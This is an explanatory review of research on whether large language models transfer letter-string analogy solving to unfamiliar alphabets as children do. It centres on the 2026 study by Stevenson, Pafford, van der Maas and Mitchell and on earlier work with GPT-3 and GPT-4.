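# Whether large language models generalize analogy solving as children do: the study by Stevenson, Pafford, van der Maas and Mitchell

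## Letter puzzles and the dispute over GPT-3, 1984 to 2024

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text and can answer questions and follow instructions. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the end of 2022 over whether LLMs can reason by analogy. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) brought children into that argument by giving the same short letter puzzles to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four LLMs. The puzzles used first the Latin alphabet, then Greek letters and finally an invented list of keyboard symbols. Children's scores stayed about the same across all three alphabets, as did adults' scores. The models, all released in 2024, got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The puzzles date from 1984, and the idea of changing the alphabet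 came from a dispute over GPT-3, an earlier LLM from OpenAI.

An analogy carries a relation from one pair of things to another. In "body is to feet as table is to ?", the solver has to find the relation between body and feet, roughly "stands on", match the table to the body, and apply the relation to get "legs". Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses a principle from one setting in another, and they grade transfer by distance. In an example from Stevenson and colleagues, comparing a pyramid to an iceberg is near transfer because the two share a visible shape, while comparing consciousness to an iceberg is far transfer because they share only the abstract idea that most of the thing is hidden. Both adults and children tend to find near analogies easier.

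Most analogies test knowledge as well as reasoning. Someone who has never heard of a chicken coop cannot complete "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to ?", however well they reason, and their wrong answer is scored the same as one caused by poor reasoning.

### Hofstadter's alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University, wanted a domain that excluded this knowledge. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter (1984) described one consisting only of the alphabet. Every letter except z has a successor, the next letter, and every letter except a has a predecessor, the previous one. The shapes of the letters do not matter, and the program he was planning would not distinguish vowels from consonants. He compared the domain to the ideal gas of physics, which does not exist but shows the general laws clearly, and hoped it would let him test theories of analogy "in a pure, uncontaminated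 way".

A letter-string analogy shows one string changing and asks for "the same" change to another. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, reading the change as "replace the last letter with its successor". But pqrd is also defensible under the literal rule "replace the last letter with d", which copies the changed letter and ignores its relation to the original. Hofstadter listed further answers, including pqss (replace the third letter with its successor) and pqrs (replace every c with d, which changes nothing because the string has no c). He put pqrt first, "hands down", but did not claim to be objective about the order of the rest. When he tried the three-letter version, with pqr as the string to change, a few people chose pqd, including some he described as intelligent.

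So here and in every experiment below, "correct" means the answer that people prefer. A solver who writes pqrd scores zero, despite having found a rule and applied it without error.

The puzzles can get much harder than this. If the target is xyz, the favourite rule fails because z has no successor. The string aababc looks jumbled until one reads it as a, ab, abc. On that reading, a, ab, abcd is a more satisfying answer than changing the final c to a d. Hofstadter argued that no fixed formula could pick the best answer in all such cases. The later tests of LLMs used much simpler puzzles.

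In 1984 Copycat was still only a planned computer program for solving these puzzles. Melanie Mitchell, one of Hofstadter's students, worked on the models with him. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, an essay in Machine Learning Times, she says she was one of the students who helped him devise thousands of the puzzles. Mitchell is now at the Santa Fe Institute and co-wrote two of the critical papers described below, as well as the study with children. She came to the dispute with a settled opinion. In a 2021 interview for Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she called neural networks "very bad" at transferring what they had learned from one kind of situation to another.

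### GPT-3 against 57 undergraduates

The first large comparison went against that opinion. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem: letter strings, grids of numbers with a missing cell, four-word analogies and short stories. They tested it zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or a set of solved examples in the prompt. The human scores for the letter strings came from 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

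Their problems combined six types of transformation with six types of "generalization". A transformation changed the first string, for example by adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, deleting a doubled letter or sorting the letters into order. A generalization made the second string differ from the first in some way, such as doubling every letter, running backwards or having an x after each letter. A plain problem has no generalization, as in "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Problems with two or three generalizations at once are hard for anyone.

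GPT-3 beat the students' average on most problem types. Overall, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64 percent of the time. Most of the advantage came from the plain problems. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse as the problems required more generalizations, and they tended to do badly on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.7 between their scores across problem subtypes. GPT-3 also did well on problems that went from letters to words, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does cold cool warm change to?" Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had an abstract notion of succession.

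They concluded that models such as GPT-3 "have acquired an emergent ability" to solve a broad range of analogy problems zero-shot. "Emergent" here means that the ability arose as a by-product of learning to predict text, without training for that purpose. They acknowledged that GPT-3's letter-string scores fell when they dropped the opening line of the prompt or phrased the problem as a full sentence, though the scores stayed within the students' range. They also acknowledged that the students clearly outperformed GPT-3 on the stories.

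The term "zero-shot" was harder to defend for the letter strings than for the number grids. Webb and colleagues had invented the grids for the experiment, so GPT-3's training data could not have included that kind of problem, but letter-string puzzles had been in books and on web pages for decades. During peer review, they acknowledged that GPT-3 might have been trained on other letter-string puzzles.

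### Shuffled letters and symbols

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, focused on that admission. They argued that if the problems or close relatives of them were in the training data, a high score could come from recall, and the claim of zero-shot reasoning lacked support. They tested this with a counterfactual task, which is a known task altered so that it is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. A solver with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered version, while one that relies on familiarity should do worse.

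They put the Latin alphabet in a random new order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and printed it above each problem. They also lengthened the step from one letter to two. With both changes, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k in the new order, and t n j r should then become t n j a.

With both alterations in place, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten problems right on four of the six transformation types. It did better on the other two, deleting a doubled letter and sorting. Hodel and West pointed out that these involve only removing or rearranging letters already in view, with no new letter needed, which may explain the better results.

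Before testing any people, Hodel and West showed these problems to Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too. To test this, they gave 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington 18 problems each. The students' scores were similar on the original and altered versions.

Martha Lewis, of the University of Amsterdam and the Santa Fe Institute, then ran a more systematic version with Mitchell. Their first paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), covered 136 people and only the plain problems. Later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* extended the work to 263 people, harder problems and two other kinds of analogy. A journal published the longer paper in February 2025 under the narrower title *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which better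 describes the models they tested (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4).

Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and made seven alphabets for each number of reordered letters. They also built symbol alphabets, which were ordered lists of 10 or 15 non-letter characters. Every problem showed its alphabet in full. Each person solved 14 problems, and the models received the same kinds of problem in the best of several prompt formats.

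The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets in use. The top row is the plain problems.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .754 | .488 | .350 | .452 |
| 1 | .358 | .333 | .175 | .271 |
| 2 | .317 | .194 | .131 | .219 |
| 3 | .260 | .160 | .078 | .195 |

People did much better than the models on the plain problems, and their accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to the next. The models' accuracy fell as the letters moved out of order and fell again, sharply, with symbols. This decline bears on the dispute because it appears only when the alphabet changes, which suggests that the models relied partly on the familiar alphabet. A low average alone could have many explanations.

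Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models failed because they could not follow the new alphabets. They asked for the next or previous item in each one. GPT-4 named the next item correctly at least 99 percent of the time and the previous item at least 93 percent of the time, in every kind of alphabet. It could evidently read the alphabets, but it still failed on puzzles that seem to require little more than that and spotting a relation.

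Lewis and Mitchell's results also cast doubt on the 2023 finding that GPT-3 outperformed people, which depended partly on which people were tested. When they reran GPT-3 on the old problems in the ordinary alphabet, it scored much as it had for Webb and colleagues. But their human participants did better on these problems than the UCLA students had, and outscored the models. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that this was due to a difference in procedure or in who took part. They had recruited their participants online and warned them that they would lose their $7 fee if they failed two attention checks.

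Humans and the GPT models also made different kinds of errors. In a sample of 184 human errors, 38.59 percent followed a defensible alternative rule, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's errors and 5.81 percent of GPT-3's. One such answer was the literal i j k e where the scorers wanted i j k m. Because the scorers counted these answers as wrong, the gap in reasoning between humans and the models was probably somewhat wider than the gap in scores.

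Two findings in the longer paper complicate the claim that people transfer and models do not. Human accuracy on the symbol alphabets also dropped substantially once a problem contained one generalization. The table shows how much of the human lead disappears on harder problems, though its rows are not strictly comparable because GPT-3 was not tested on symbol problems with one generalization, and nobody was tested on symbol problems with two or three. The finding that human performance is steady therefore applies only to easy puzzles.

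Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids, in which a solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid by working out the pattern across rows and columns. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced the digits with symbols. GPT-4 went from .810 to .792, GPT-3.5 from .813 to .790, and people from .715 to .704. But the symbol grids left out "progressions", in which numbers rise or fall by a fixed step, because the symbols had no order. The remaining problems required noticing that items repeat, rotate or combine. (The digit averages seem to include progressions, so the comparison is not exact.) Unfamiliar symbols alone, it appears, did little to lower the models' accuracy, although the models struggled when they had to use an unfamiliar *order*. The models outscored people on both versions of the grids, but moving the empty cell away from its usual bottom-right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy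 to .477 without hurting people's.

In the University of Amsterdam press release *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell concluded that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". This conclusion goes further than the scores, which show where performance broke down but not why. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu proposed a different cause, a specific difficulty with counting.

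In a replication with another model, the letter strings were again the least secure part of the 2023 result. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, on the original materials. They confirmed the reported effects for the number grids and, with an enlarged set of items, for the stories, but Mixtral did not beat the human baseline on letter strings. Because the model was different, this is little evidence about GPT-3 itself, but it is some evidence against treating GPT-3's score as typical of LLMs of its time. All of these models are now several generations old.

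### Why compare models with children

Hodel and West remarked that adults would be expected to outscore children on these tests, yet we know that children are capable of zero-shot reasoning. Scoring lower than some human group is therefore not evidence that a solver lacks this ability, and ranking solvers by score settles little. A better test is whether a solver's score holds up when the material changes. Children are useful here because they score below adults on letter strings to begin with. If a child does only moderately well in one alphabet but equally well in the next, the child has still transferred something.

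Children are also interesting because psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes they make. At 3 or 4 they can already solve analogies like the one about the body and the table, if they know the things involved and the problem is framed causally. When the problem is harder or less familiar, they tend to rely on association. Asked what goes with a chicken as a doghouse goes with a dog, a young child may answer "egg", which is strongly associated with chickens but has nothing to do with doghouses. Older children and adults say "chicken coop".

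*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that children shift gradually from association to relations, mostly between the ages of 4 and 8. In eye-tracking studies, children up to about 8 tend to look first at the third term, the chicken, and sometimes ignore the first pair. Limited working memory and difficulty suppressing the first answer that comes to mind both seem to play a part. From about age 12, people consistently go through all the steps.

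An LLM learns from which words occur near each other, so one might expect it to give answers like "egg". Johnson and colleagues, including Stevenson, tested whether association could explain how LLMs solve word analogies. Their data on children came from an online learning game in which 14,006 Dutch pupils aged 7 to 12 answered 872 analogies. Each analogy offered five answers, all associated with the third term. The researchers gave the same analogies, in Dutch, to eight language models and removed 17 faulty analogies before the analysis.

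All eight models performed at or above the level of the children. Five were around the level of 12-year-olds, and the best three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got between 84 and 86 percent right, about the same as adults.

Johnson and colleagues then deleted the first pair. With only "chicken is to ?" and the five options, a model has no relation to carry over, so any success above the one in five expected from guessing has to come from association. The models still solved between 28 and 62 percent of the items, and Gemini solved the most. The researchers then rescored each model on the full analogies, leaving out the items it had solved without the first pair. Claude dropped from 86 to 80 percent, GPT-4o from 85 to 76 and Gemini from 84 to 73. The other five models got around half right.

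The children did much worse on the leftover items. On the sets that remained for the three best models, 12-year-olds averaged 40 to 44 percent, while 7-year-olds averaged 10 to 15 percent, which is worse than guessing. A child who picks the strongest association will do worse than guessing on items where that association is wrong.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on association, as young children do, but that association did not fully account for their scores. The second conclusion seems better supported. Adults who saw only the third term picked the right answer 57 percent of the time, so showing that association can solve an item does not show that a given solver used it. When a model chose a wrong option, it was often different from the wrong option most children chose. GPT-4o and Gemini made errors somewhat more like those of adults, though the evidence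 is thin, with only four adults per item.

Word analogies are of limited further use here because solving them also depends on vocabulary and word associations. Letter-string puzzles depend much less on either. A child needs to understand what it means for one item to follow another in a list, and the experimenter can show the child the list.

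## The experiment with children, adults and four models

Stevenson and colleagues say they were the first to give letter-string analogies to children. They preregistered the study in 2023, filing a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and analyses so that readers could check what they had decided in advance. Their main departure from that plan was to report on four newer models instead of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They also dropped a planned "partially correct" category, so the published scores count each answer as either right or wrong.

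The November 2024 preprint had "like people can" in its title. The researchers later changed "people" to "children", and the journal version was published in April 2026, when the models were nearly two years old.

Stevenson and her colleagues predicted that LLMs and adults would do equally well in the Latin alphabet, and better than the children. They also predicted that people's scores would stay about the same in the Greek and symbol alphabets. They suspected that the models' scores would not, although earlier studies had found conflicting results.

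### Who took part

The children were 44 pupils from one public Montessori school in the Netherlands, with an average age of 8.26 years. Two did not finish, leaving 42. The school does not use tablets or computers with this age group, so the researchers demonstrated the tablet in person. They also gave the instructions aloud because children this age have limited reading ability. The children then worked alone.

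The 62 adults came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research. They lived in the Netherlands or a neighbouring country, had finished secondary school and were 24 years old on average. They had to be fluent in English, have no language disorders and have a good record in earlier studies. The researchers started with 68 adults and dropped six who had left too many problems unanswered.

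The adults were a selected group, while the children were everyone in the participating classes. This selection may explain some of the gap between adults and children, but it matters less for the main question of how each group's score changes from one alphabet to the next.

The researchers tried eleven models from four companies and reported mainly on the newest and largest from each, which also did best. These were Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Gemma-2 27B from Google, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama-3.1 405B from Meta. 27B and 405B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Gemma is a fifteenth the size of Llama, which makes its low scores below less surprising. Larger models generally did better, most clearly on the symbols.

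### Five puzzles in three alphabets

Each person solved two practice problems and then 15 test problems, five in each alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues used only the simplest rules from the 2023 study by Webb and colleagues, ones they expected children to know. The five Latin problems were these:

| Item | Example | String to change | Expected answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b → a c | g h | g i | Replace the last letter with its successor |
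| 2 | c d → c c e e | m n | m m o o | Replace the last letter with its successor and double both letters |
| 3 | e f → e h | k l | k n | Replace the last letter with its second successor |
| 4 | d e → d f f | g h | g i i | Replace the last letter with its successor and double it |
| 5 | c d → b d | m m n n | l l n n | Replace the first letter with its predecessor |

Item 5 was the hardest for every group. In the example, c becomes b, the letter before it, and d stays the same. The string to change, m m n n, has each letter twice, so the solver has to treat m m as a single unit that corresponds to c and replace it with l l, which gives l l n n. Changing only the first character gives l m n n, which counts as wrong.

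The Greek version has the same structure. β γ changes to α γ, so ν ν ξ ξ should change to μ μ ξ ξ. Stevenson and colleagues chose Greek for near transfer because its letters look somewhat like Latin ones but were unfamiliar to the children.

The study used the keyboard symbols to test far transfer. The children could tell them apart, and the models had encountered all of them in other contexts, but neither had seen them in this order. In the symbol version of item 5, `^ #` changes to `! #`, and `= = : :` should change to `{ { : :`. Nobody knows by heart that `{` comes before `=`, so the solver has to look it up in the list.

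The list printed in the article's description of the materials, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`, does not fit this answer. With that list, the answer to item 5 would be `? ? : :`, and the answer to item 4 would also change. Item 2 would have no answer, because its answer is the symbol after `:` and the printed list ends there. The answer key makes sense only if the list has no question mark and ends with a closing bracket, as in `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { = : )`.

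A misprint in the symbol list seems the most likely explanation for its mismatch with the answer key. Someone following the printed list could match the key on only two of the five symbol problems, but the adults got 89 percent of the symbol problems right, so they almost certainly saw a list that fits the key. The models' symbol scores are too low to support the same inference, but the article describes one symbol list for everyone, so the models presumably received the correct one too.

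### How the models took the test

One run of a model gives one set of answers, which is hard to compare with a group of 42 or 62 people. Stevenson and colleagues therefore made extra versions of each problem by moving all its letters between one and four places along the alphabet. A problem that changes a b to a c and then asks about l m, for example, turns into one that changes b c to b d and asks about m n. They combined these versions into 55 different tests and gave every test to every model. (The results table lists 54 runs per model and 41 children, one fewer of each than the text.)

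These runs are slightly different tests of the same program, so they are not much like tests of 55 people. The spread in a model's scores reflects which letters came up, while the spread in the children's scores also reflects differences between children.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. They also limited each response to 10 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That left room for an answer but not for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model can write out before answering.

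Stevenson and colleagues began each conversation by telling the model that the puzzles would use the letters or symbols in a given list. Each problem then repeated the list and took the form "If [A] changes to [B], what does [C] change to?" The same five rules came back in the same order in each alphabet, so the researchers kept the earlier problems and the model's answers in the conversation to let the model learn during the test, as people could. Without this history, the models generally did worse.

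The researchers chose the wording of the question after trying five alternatives. The chosen wording averaged .74 correct across the four models, and the weakest averaged .52. Llama was especially sensitive to the wording, scoring .71 with the chosen one and .35 with the weakest. Claude did slightly better with a different wording, but the trial used too few problems for that difference to mean much. Another candidate, the format that Webb and colleagues had found best, put each string in square brackets. It worked less well with the symbols, probably because brackets are symbols themselves. Choosing the wording by its results gave the models some help that people did not get, so a bad prompt is a less likely explanation for the models' failures.

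Otherwise Stevenson and colleagues tried to keep the conditions alike, and gave the models the instructions they had spoken to the children. Some differences remained:

- People saw real Greek letters, while the models saw their names, such as "alpha beta". The researchers chose this form because the models could recite the Greek alphabet in it.
- The models received a worked example, "if a changes to b, then j changes to k". People had the same problem as a practice item, without being told whether they had solved it. (The adults did get a different kind of help, a simple example with feedback.)
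- The children heard the Greek and symbol alphabets described as "secret code" letters. For adults and models they were an alphabet and an ordered list.

The Greek letters are the most important of these, because a model that can list "alpha, beta, gamma" has already learned the order, whereas most of the children presumably had not. In terms of familiarity, the Greek problems were therefore a less demanding test of transfer for the models than for the children. The worked example also favoured the models, though it shows only the easiest rule. The "secret code" wording may have made the task more fun for the children, but the study cannot show whether it affected their scores.

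### The scores

The table gives the average share of correct answers. The last column covers all 15 problems.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | .88 | .91 | .89 | .89 |
| Children | .62 | .66 | .67 | .66 |
| GPT-4o | .85 | .63 | .48 | .65 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | .79 | .74 | .27 | .60 |
| Claude 3.5 | .68 | .62 | .46 | .58 |
| Gemma-2 27B | .60 | .39 | .14 | .38 |

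The predictions for the Latin alphabet were partly right. GPT-4o did about as well as the adults, and Llama did nearly as well, but Claude and Gemma did not do clearly better than the children.

Adults and children scored slightly higher in the unfamiliar Greek and symbol alphabets than in the Latin one. All four models scored lower in Greek than in Latin, and lower still with symbols. From Latin to symbols, Claude's score fell by 22 percentage points, GPT-4o's by 37, Gemma's by 46 and Llama's by 52.

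Stevenson and colleagues used an analysis of variance to check whether differences like these could be due to chance. For each group, this test compares the differences between the three alphabet averages with the variation in individual scores that the alphabet does not explain. The resulting ratio, F, is usually close to 1 if the alphabet makes no difference. It was 0.95 for the adults and 0.27 for the children. For the models it ranged from 29.5 for Claude to 135 for Llama, and values that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. When the researchers compared the alphabets in pairs, each model's drops from Latin to Greek and from Greek to symbols were statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple comparisons.

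With only about 40 children, the test could have missed a small decline. The children averaged 5 points higher with the symbols than with the Latin alphabet, and a rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A true decline of up to about 6 points therefore remains possible, though it would still be much smaller than the smallest decline among the models.

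Individual scores varied more with the symbols than with the Latin alphabet. The standard deviation rose from .22 to .30 for children and from .16 to .23 for adults. Some people may have found the new alphabet harder while others found it easier, so the finding that children transfer describes the group and may not hold for every child.

Practice may have helped keep people's scores level. Everyone started with the Latin alphabet, and children had seen each of the five rules twice before they reached the last alphabet. Applying a rule from the letters to the symbols is still the kind of transfer the study was designed to measure, but the results do not show that children would do equally well if they started with the symbols. The models had a similar chance to learn from the earlier problems, which were still in the conversation, but their scores fell anyway.

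Over all 15 problems, GPT-4o and the children scored almost the same, at .65 and .66, but their results differed by alphabet. GPT-4o was 23 points ahead of the children in the Latin alphabet, 3 points behind in Greek and 19 points behind with the symbols. This decline across alphabets is the main finding.

Llama still beat the children on the Greek alphabet, .74 to .66, and GPT-4o and Claude were within 4 points of them. All three models scored significantly lower than they had on the Latin alphabet, but only Gemma was far below the children. The study's headline would be hard to justify from these near-transfer results alone, because the large gap between the children and the better models appears only with the symbols.

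In a December 2025 press release, the University of Amsterdam also relied on the symbol problems, summing up the result as "Children score 67%, AI only 34%". These figures are the averages for the children and the four models on those problems alone. On the Latin alphabet, the models averaged 73 percent and the children 62. On the Greek alphabet, the models averaged 60 percent and the children 66, and across all 15 problems the models averaged about 55 percent and the children 66. Without Gemma, the models' average on the symbol problems rises from 34 to 40 percent.

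The release added that the children "even performed better" in the symbol alphabet. Their average was higher, but the difference is well within what chance would produce. The release also reported that the models "sometimes dropped below 20%", though Gemma's .14 on the symbols is the only average that low among the four models. It described the four as some of "today's leading AI models", although each of the companies had released newer ones by December 2025.

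## Why the models failed on unfamiliar alphabets

A model might get a symbol puzzle wrong for several reasons. For example, it might lose its place in the new list, or read the list correctly but miss how the example works. Stevenson and colleagues tried to distinguish such causes by breaking down the scores by puzzle, giving the models two simpler tasks and sorting the wrong answers into types. Children and adults did not take the simpler tasks, so those results apply only to the models.

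### Scores on each puzzle

The table gives the share of correct answers to each of the five puzzles, averaged over the three alphabets.

| Group | 1: successor | 2: successor, both doubled | 3: second successor | 4: successor, doubled | 5: predecessor, doubled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | .97 | .94 | .82 | .94 | .81 |
| Children | .85 | .75 | .52 | .76 | .38 |
| GPT-4o | .92 | .73 | .45 | .78 | .39 |
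| Llama-3.1 405B | .83 | .62 | .53 | .57 | .44 |
| Claude 3.5 | .90 | .65 | .54 | .62 | .20 |
| Gemma-2 27B | .62 | .27 | .38 | .37 | .25 |

Every group did best on item 1. Item 5 was the hardest for every group, and item 3 was the second hardest for all but Gemma. GPT-4o's scores were within 7 points of the children's on every item. So the models struggled with much the same puzzles as people did. Because these scores combine the alphabets, we can't use them to explain why the models got worse with symbols and the children did not.

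Stevenson and colleagues attribute the low scores on item 5 to the predecessor rule, because most groups found item 2 much easier even though it also involves doubled letters. But the example in item 2 shows the doubling, while in item 5 the doubling appears only in the string to change. Item 5 is also the only puzzle that changes the first letter. Any of these features could make it hard.

### Naming neighbours and applying one rule

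The Next-Previous Letter Task removed the analogy. The researchers gave each model an ordered list and asked which item came one or two places before or after a given one. In the Latin alphabet, for example, the item two places after c is e. They asked 20 questions, five of each of the four kinds.

All the models did better with letters one place away than two. Claude did similarly well in all three alphabets, although its analogy scores had fallen from one alphabet to the next. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, although its analogy scores had already dropped between those two. An inability to read the list cannot explain these declines. Lewis and Mitchell had reached the same conclusion about GPT-4, but had asked only about immediately neighbouring letters.

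Llama, by contrast, handled Latin and Greek but not the symbols, just as it had on the analogies, so trouble finding neighbouring letters could account for much of its decline. Gemma was erratic and did worse with Greek than with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that performance on this task could explain the models' difficulty with item 3, which requires the letter two places ahead, but not with item 5, because they could usually name the previous letter.

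There were only five questions of each kind, so one answer changes a score by 20 points. The wording may also have helped the models, because the list was described as "ordered", a word that does not appear in the analogy prompt as printed in the article.

The Rule Check Task returned to analogies, using the original prompt but only one rule per puzzle. For example, if d changes to c, then h should change to g. Four of the rules moved a letter one or two places forward or back. The other two repeated the last letter (c d → c d d) or both letters (c d → c c d d).

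The models could apply all six rules in the Latin alphabet, and they could handle repetition in Greek and with symbols. They applied the rules that depend on order less reliably in Greek, where Claude did best and GPT-4o came second. With symbols, all four models had trouble with the second successor rule and both predecessor rules, and the plain successor rule worked only sometimes.

The models failed when the answer depended on a character's position in the list. They succeeded with repetition, which doesn't require knowing that position, so the failures can't be explained by an inability to process the symbols, follow the format of the question or apply a rule from an example to a new string.

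Claude's results on the two tasks are the most informative. It could name the symbol before a given one when asked directly, but had trouble when it had to infer "previous" from an example. The direct question requires one search of the list, while the analogy requires a search to discover that c comes just before d and another to find what comes just before h. The models also had to complete both searches without writing out any steps. This pattern would also fit Webb and colleagues' proposal that the models failed because they have difficulty counting places.

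Stevenson and colleagues argue that the models' grasp of an alphabet as an ordered sequence does not carry over to a new list, and that the models seem "unable to create on-the-fly representations of novel alphabets". On this account, a model relies on an order that it learned in training, and a list in the prompt works less well. They add that training to predict the next piece of text would favour the successor over the predecessor.

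This explanation fits the Rule Check Task well. The researchers also apply it to the Next-Previous Letter Task, but it does not fit Claude's results there, because Claude did about as well with symbols as with letters. The evidence better supports a narrower explanation for Claude, which is that it could use a new order when a question explicitly referred to it, but often failed to do so when the relation in a puzzle was unstated.

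### The wrong answers

The researchers sorted wrong answers automatically. One type was the literal answer, such as g c c instead of g i i. "One rule" answers apply only part of the change, such as g i or g h h. "Wrong rule" answers apply another rule from the set, such as successor instead of predecessor. The table gives each type as a share of all answers. It leaves out answers that copied one of the given strings, which were at most 2 percent of any group's answers, and the 5 percent of children's answers that were blank.

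| Group | Correct | Literal | One rule | Wrong rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | .89 | .00 | .02 | .00 | .09 |
| Children | .66 | .00 | .06 | .01 | .23 |
| GPT-4o | .65 | .13 | .07 | .02 | .12 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | .60 | .08 | .10 | .02 | .20 |
| Claude 3.5 | .58 | .05 | .19 | .08 | .09 |
| Gemma-2 27B | .38 | .21 | .12 | .05 | .22 |

The models used the literal rule in 5 to 21 percent of their answers, while people never did. This difference may not hold for harder puzzles, since some adults in Lewis and Mitchell's study did give literal answers.

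Literal answers are defensible, and counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's overall score from .65 to .78, well above the children's .66. The literal rule requires no knowledge of the list, so a model that cannot use the list's order might fall back on that rule. But the published table combines the alphabets, so it does not show whether literal answers became more common with symbols.

Claude's most common error was to apply only part of the rule. It could apply each rule separately in the Latin alphabet, so its modest score there probably reflects trouble combining rules.

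Children's errors tended to be further from the expected answer than the models' errors. Stevenson and colleagues measured this with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. On the Latin version of item 5, where the expected answer is "l l n n", three children answered "m m". GPT-4o answered "l m m n" in six runs on this item or a variant of it. Stevenson and colleagues report a distance of 6 for the children's answer and 2 for GPT-4o's.

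The edit distance of 6 is correct only if spaces count. Changing "m m" to "l l" takes two substitutions and adding "n n" takes two insertions, which makes 4 edits, and the other two are the spaces before the added letters. GPT-4o's answer already has the right length, so its distance is 2 either way. Including spaces counts each missing letter as two edits and exaggerates the gap between short answers and full-length ones, although "m m" is still further off if only letters count.

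The models' wrong answers averaged just under 2 edits from the correct answer in every alphabet. The models typically got one or two letters right and one or two wrong. Adults' errors were further off than the models' only with symbols, and adults made few errors to measure. The researchers suggest that some children switched from analogy to strategies that the error categories did not cover.

### Symbol order, earlier puzzles and model size

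The Greek alphabet follows the order of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, but the symbol list did not. This difference could also have affected the models, so Stevenson and colleagues ran a smaller test with the symbols in Unicode order, beginning `! # $ %`.

| Model | Latin | Greek | Symbols, original order | Symbols, Unicode order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | .84 | .72 | .40 | .72 |
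| GPT-4o | .76 | .60 | .60 | .60 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | .72 | .68 | .20 | .28 |
| Gemma-2 27B | .64 | .48 | .04 | .36 |

When the symbols were in Unicode order, Claude's symbol score rose to the level of its Greek score. GPT-4o's symbol score did not change, but in this smaller test it had already matched its Greek score. So with this ordering, neither model did worse on far transfer than on near transfer.

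The researchers say that their main finding still held, and all four models did score lower with the reordered symbols than in Latin. But judging by the standard errors, each score is based on only about 25 answers. Claude's remaining drop was 12 points and GPT-4o's was 16, but I calculate margins of error of roughly 22 and 26 points, so either drop could be due to chance. Llama's drop of 44 points is much larger than chance would explain.

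Claude's improvement can still support the researchers' explanation. Tables of characters in Unicode order are common in programming material, so Claude had probably seen this order in training. If so, the reordered list was not a new alphabet to Claude. The improvement also means that the size of Claude's decline in the main experiment depended partly on which order the researchers chose.

The researchers also tested the models without the earlier puzzles and answers in the conversation. Llama's score on the symbols rose from .20 to .43 and Gemma's from .04 to .20, although most other scores fell. Llama's drop from Latin to symbols shrank from 56 points to 24. The history may have misled the models on the symbols because it contained their own mistakes and answers in other alphabets.

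Stevenson and colleagues say that scores in both Greek and symbols remained lower in this check, but their figures support this only for symbols. Without the history, Llama scored .67 in both Latin and Greek, and Claude scored higher in Greek (.75) than in Latin (.65). These samples were about as small as those in the Unicode test. Scores for what appears to be the same condition also differ between the two checks. For example, with the history included, Llama scored .56 in Greek in one check and .68 in the other.

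Larger models did better, but the researchers found the same weakness in both large and small models. The clearest comparison is within Llama-3.1, which they tested at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Even the largest version did badly on the symbols in the main experiment. The comparison from GPT-3 to GPT-4o is less clear because those models differ not only in size but also by several years of other improvements.

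### Looking inside the models

Stevenson and colleagues support their explanation with a study of how a model represents "next" and "previous" internally. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier parts of the text. Each head outputs a vector, a list of numbers that researchers can record and compare across prompts.

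Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that represent a concept the same way however a prompt presents it. They gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 examples of the same concept in different forms, such as opposites in English, opposites in French and a multiple-choice version. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs that shared a concept were more similar than pairs that did not. This method, representational similarity analysis, gives each head a correlation score, which is higher for heads that group prompts by concept.

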